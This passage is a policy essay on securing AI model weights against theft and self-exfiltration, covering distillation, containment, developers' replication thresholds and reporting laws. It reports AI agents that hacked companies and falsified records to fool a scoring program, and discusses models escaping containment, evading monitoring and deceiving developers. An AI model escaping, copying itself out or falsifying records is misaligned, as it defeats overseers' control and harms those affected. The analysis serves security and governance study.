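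The rules for employees would be a reasonable starting point for AI agents. An agent that manages servers could work without permission to read its own weights, use passwords that expire, and need a person's approval for sensitive actions. These limits would remove the easiest route to self-exfiltration, in which the agent's login already lets it read the weights. They would be harder to enforce if AI systems also did much of the checking. Anthropic has used Claude to help review routine changes to code that its security depends on, especially in less sensitive files.

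### Acquiring the capability without the file

Distillation needs only answers. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had already identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude.

Suppose a competitor collects 16 million answers averaging 1,000 tokens each. At Fable 5's output price, they would cost about $800,000, plus the price of the prompts. The total would be a small fraction of the training costs given earlier, though the competitor would still have to train a model on the answers. The answers would take up about 64 GB, and sending them would not set off an alarm about outgoing data, because the developer would be giving customers what they had ordered. RAND recommends limiting how much anyone can ask with the same credentials. But if the competitor spread the requests over 20,000 accounts, it would ask only 800 questions from each.

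A distilled model doesn't necessarily match the original. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that even if the Chinese company DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, which he had not seen proven, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. He was writing in early 2025, soon after the release of GPT-4.5. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, but it is unclear how much of that came from distillation.

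Distillation also works best for skills the model displays. Because Fable 5 passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8, a distiller who asks for exploits should get the older model's answers, but someone with the weights could ask the newer model directly. Access control can therefore limit what people learn from a model's answers, which weight security cannot do.

#### Theft of training methods

A rival can also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's later report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, deals with the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements of this kind halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, the saving after t months is:

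saving = 2^(t ÷ 8)

A company that steals two years' worth of methods could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. It would still need data, hardware and enough skilled people to use the methods.

These methods are much harder to guard than weights. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can reveal one in a conversation or a conference talk. A cap on outgoing data won't stop someone from taking a secret that fits into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal such knowledge, and the experts they consulted thought the ones that involve people were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

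Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. They define five levels of protection, parallel to those for weights. The first two require little more than good ordinary practice. The fourth and fifth might involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A company that wants to protect its methods also has to secure its weights, because someone with the weights can work out some of the methods from them.

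These measures could slow the research they are supposed to protect, since researchers learn from one another. The trade-off is milder for weights, because most staff can use them without being able to copy them.

### Whether it is worth trying to keep states out

Brundage calls people "security doomers" if they think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He considers the position reasonable. An attacker can try many routes and needs to succeed only once, and states have huge budgets. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, for example, reportedly cost about $1 billion. AI companies also depend on complicated software and hardware from many suppliers, and on employees who may be spies or victims of blackmail.

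The pessimists also argue that better security would hold companies back. When Brundage wrote, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. A company whose research slowed by half because of better security would soon fall behind, and its researchers might leave for a rival. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign staff American companies rely on.

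Brundage accepts most of this but thinks the pessimists set the goal too high. He doubts that companies can protect most of their training methods at an acceptable cost. He considers weights more practical to protect because the file is large and hardly anyone needs direct access to it. He imagines data centres whose cables carry only approved kinds of requests and answers, up to a daily limit, and where anything else triggers a review. Weights could leave only with several people's consent. He would apply the strictest measures only to the most capable or sensitive models, and have governments help pay for technology that every company could use.

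His examples of successful security are encouraging but not very close to the case of AI. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, but the theft of a weapon is easier to notice than the copying of a file. Companies also manage to protect the private keys that secure internet traffic, but such a key can stay inside one specialised device, while a large model has to run across many GPUs. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, was an important next step, but it was not ready for large production models when RAND and Brundage wrote.

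Brundage hopes to make stealing a model much more expensive than building an equivalent one. This is more realistic than perfect security, and it is easier to achieve for models that competitors can soon reproduce. It is hardest for the most expensive models, which he most wants to protect. Theft may also be cheap for a state that already has the tools, so the full cost of an operation like Stuxnet is the wrong figure to compare with the cost of training.

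#### Security as a way of buying time

Thiergart is more pessimistic about the long run and says that no system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely. She doesn't argue the point in her talk, but a plausible reason is that a contained system is useful only if people act on its answers or run its code, and a system far more capable than they are might use either to get out. Her claim doesn't imply that today's models are impossible to contain. She still wants strong containment because it could prevent a model from immediately copying itself out or taking over a data centre, which would give people time to find better solutions.

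The value of that time depends on how quickly public models catch up and how defenders use the delay. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months, according to the estimates given earlier. If a cap on outgoing data stretches a theft that begins on release day to 105 days, or about three and a half months, the stolen model will have lost at least half its lead by the time the thief has a full copy. A defence that held for a year might remove the lead altogether. But if public models could cause the same harm by then, the only benefit would be a year for defenders to prepare for it.

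Thiergart also gives a reason to protect data centres that doesn't depend on a copy getting out, and that applies even if China catches up and publishes most of its models. Once AI systems do much of AI research, rival states will have a strong incentive to sabotage each other's models, and a company that loses weeks or months to an attack might never recover its position.

She wanted SL5 to be available within three years of her talk, and preferably sooner. SL5 may require cutting systems off from outside networks, and she leaves open whether a model could still answer requests if that were done. RAND likewise says that companies need further research before they can offer a model to customers at SL5. Until somebody develops suitable hardware, a developer may have to choose between selling access to its best model and protecting it at the highest level.

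## When company policies and laws treat a copy as a danger in itself

The largest developers have published policies that link stronger security to particular capabilities, and some have legal duties if they lose a copy of a model's weights. Such rules could apply to any lost copy, only to copies of sufficiently capable models, or only after somebody has been hurt. The rules below don't use the terms strong, middle and weak, so matching them to those readings requires interpretation.

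### Anthropic's threshold for replication

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) distinguished the risks of using a model from "containment risks", which come from "merely possessing a powerful AI model". Its two examples were a thief who uses a stolen model to make weapons of mass destruction and a model that escapes while the company is using it internally.

Anthropic applied this only to powerful models, so its policy fits the middle reading rather than the strong one. It sorted models by capability into AI safety levels (ASLs). A chess program or a language model from 2018 was at ASL-1 and needed no containment measures, however many copies existed. Claude 2, then the company's latest model, was at ASL-2, and Anthropic did not believe that merely possessing such a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

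A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic defined those signs as an overall success rate of 50% on a set of test tasks, with nobody trying to stop the model. A model also qualified if it could reach that rate after further training that cost less than 1% of the original training. Anthropic would have to secure an ASL-3 model's weights so that criminals were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. It promised to pause training if its models were about to outgrow its containment measures.

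In October 2024, version 2.0 turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would no longer have to apply them automatically. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that replication at the levels it first considered did not require ASL-3 protection.

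A commenter on the company's announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, complained that Anthropic had "downgraded" the threshold without explaining why. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the old policy covered containment, including stopping a model from exfiltrating itself, while the new one covered only security against theft. It acknowledged that the old policy had not really dealt with self-exfiltration at ASL-3 either.

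Later evidence supports Anthropic's view that the original 50% threshold was too low. Models' success rate on AISI's simplified replication tests reached 60% in 2025, and no catastrophe followed. AISI used different tasks, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a model could score above 50% in a laboratory and still be far from surviving on its own.

Anthropic's reasoning allowed for a higher threshold, but none of the later versions in the change log adds one. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research. The threshold for misaligned systems covers those that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so an escaped agent running on rented GPUs wouldn't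 meet it. Anthropic now seems more worried about models in trusted positions than about replication in the wild, which METR also gave a lower priority than other threats.

### Theft as one route among others

Version 3.4 treats theft as one way for people to obtain a dangerous capability. At both weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products "or via theft of model weights". This is close to the weak reading, since a stolen copy and an ordinary account both give access to the same capability. For new kinds of weapons and for automated research, Anthropic recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4. It doesn't promise to meet all these recommendations alone, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set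 the pace of development.

Anthropic adds that developers who follow a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. The danger of a copy would then depend on who holds it, even if the model could automate AI research, which contradicts the strong reading.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard and explained why it did not consider theft the main route to harm. Its weapons scenarios involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. In its scenarios about automated AI research, the main danger was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which can happen without the weights leaving it.

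The argument about sabotage has held up well, since the July agents did serious harm from OpenAI's own servers. The argument about jailbreaks is weaker, because a developer can block a jailbreak it discovers but can't withdraw weights that a thief has posted online.

Anthropic has also changed how it treats competitors' models when judging the risk of its own. In 2023, it said that a model's safety level might fall if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous. It wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models already create much of the risk. If this plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. By the same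 reasoning, the theft of a model would seem less serious if competitors already had equally capable ones.

### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, tracked models' autonomy, including their ability to survive and replicate. In April 2025, the company moved replication to a new group of "Research Categories". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes these as areas that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI develops threat models and better tests for these areas.

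OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Replication seems to meet the last criterion if one accepts the irreversibility argument. OpenAI moved replication to its research categories, which The Decoder describes as areas that OpenAI does not yet understand well or cannot test adequately, so the move doesn't mean that OpenAI considers replication harmless.

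In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi argues that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is hopeless, especially for autonomous replication. The objection is reasonable because, if replication is hard to reverse, a developer that waits until it understands the threat well may act too late. Experiments by Air and colleagues show that replication has also become easier to measure.

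OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework sorts models into three tiers for loss of control. A model in the highest tier outperforms leading experts, evades monitoring and can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". Replication could be part of that, but the tiers describe capabilities and don't cover whether anybody has copied the weights. OpenAI lists protections for unreleased weights, including encryption and approval by several people, but doesn't tie them to a tier.

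#### Changes after the summer of 2026

The July attack led OpenAI to tighten its containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites the attack and the hacking ability of Astra, a then unreleased model, as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The company was restricting network access and permissions in its research systems and preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxes for models under development and close monitoring of those in internal use.

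All these measures make break-outs harder, and some would make it harder for a model to get its weights out. But the July agents didn't copy their weights, so the attack provides little evidence about whether replication should have its own threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect before the attack became public. The policy changes listed in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concern weapons, automated research and the reports themselves.

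### Reporting a stolen model

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so it wouldn't apply to the leaked nursery-rhyme model. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the definition quoted in a California State Assembly analysis. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that lawmakers added the injury condition in late amendments.

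Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that governments need such reports to intervene before an incident becomes a catastrophe. Requiring an injury before stolen weights count as a critical safety incident defeats much of that purpose. The 24-hour deadline doesn't solve the problem, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

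The injury requirement helps exclude trivial reports. "Unauthorized access" could otherwise include an employee who briefly had the wrong permissions, and an office that receives many minor reports might overlook a serious one. But lawmakers could have excluded trivial cases by requiring a serious breach instead of an injury. That would have allowed earlier notice, which matters because the developer needs other people's help to stop a stolen copy.

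New York started with a broader rule. Under the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, the theft or escape of weights counted as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's text with California's, almost word for word. Legislators won back some stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

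They did not win back the broader rule on weights. Hochul signed the amended text on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, quotes the same condition of death or bodily injury. New York will require faster reporting, within 72 hours, once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has no such condition for weights. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. The code's examples include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights by people or by the model itself.

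Suppose a thief copies a frontier model on 1 March 2027 and first injures somebody with it on 1 July. If the developer learns of each event on the day it happens, it must report the theft to the EU by 6 March. Neither New York's nor California's rule on stolen weights would require a report until the injury four months later. The developer would then have until 4 July to report to New York and until 16 July to report to California.

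| Event | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief copies frontier weights, nobody hurt | No report | No report | Within 5 days if the breach is serious |
| Someone uses the copy and injures a person | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes, and the theft itself was already reportable |
| Agents hack a company, weights in place, nobody hurt | Unclear | Unclear | Probably within 5 days |

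The last row describes an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether such an attack would count in California, because the state's definition of a critical safety incident also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July agents falsified some records, but mainly to fool a scoring program, and lawyers could disagree about whether that qualifies.

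#### Duties that apply before a theft

California's prevention rules are closer to the middle reading than its reporting rules are. Large developers must explain how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, and this duty applies even if nobody is hurt.

The EU code also commits developers to protecting their weights, but it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption applies the idea of marginal risk, since stealing the weaker model would give a thief little that he couldn't already download.

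California's lawmakers chose a different baseline. Under SB 53, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), catastrophic risk excludes information already publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse its model's dangerous answers by pointing out that GLM-5.3 would give the same ones. This resembles Anthropic's 2023 position and prevents each new model from lowering the standard for the next.

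### The export rule on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department added model weights to its list of technologies that need an export licence. The entry, ECCN 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Companies needed a licence to send the weights abroad, with an exception for firms based in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule came closer than any of the others to treating a copy as a danger in itself, because the licence requirement applied even without evidence that the recipient planned to do harm.

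Even so, it applied only to models above a certain size, using computing power as a proxy for capability. That proxy, which SB 53 also uses, becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model equal to one that needed 10^26 calculations in January 2025 would need only about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, well below the threshold.

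The rule excluded published weights. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being, and it did not want to control closed models weaker than the best published one. The exclusion makes sense on the middle reading, combined with marginal risk, because a licence can limit the spread of a file only while somebody still controls it, and restricting a model achieves little when a better one is free to download. It would make no sense on the strong reading, since nobody can take back published weights.

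The rule would have done little to stop theft directly, because someone stealing weights would ignore the licence requirement. It could have helped indirectly by requiring companies to meet security conditions before storing their weights in foreign data centres.

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. These objections mostly concerned the rule's limits on exporting AI chips to much of the world, so they don't show that the department considered it safe to send closed weights abroad.
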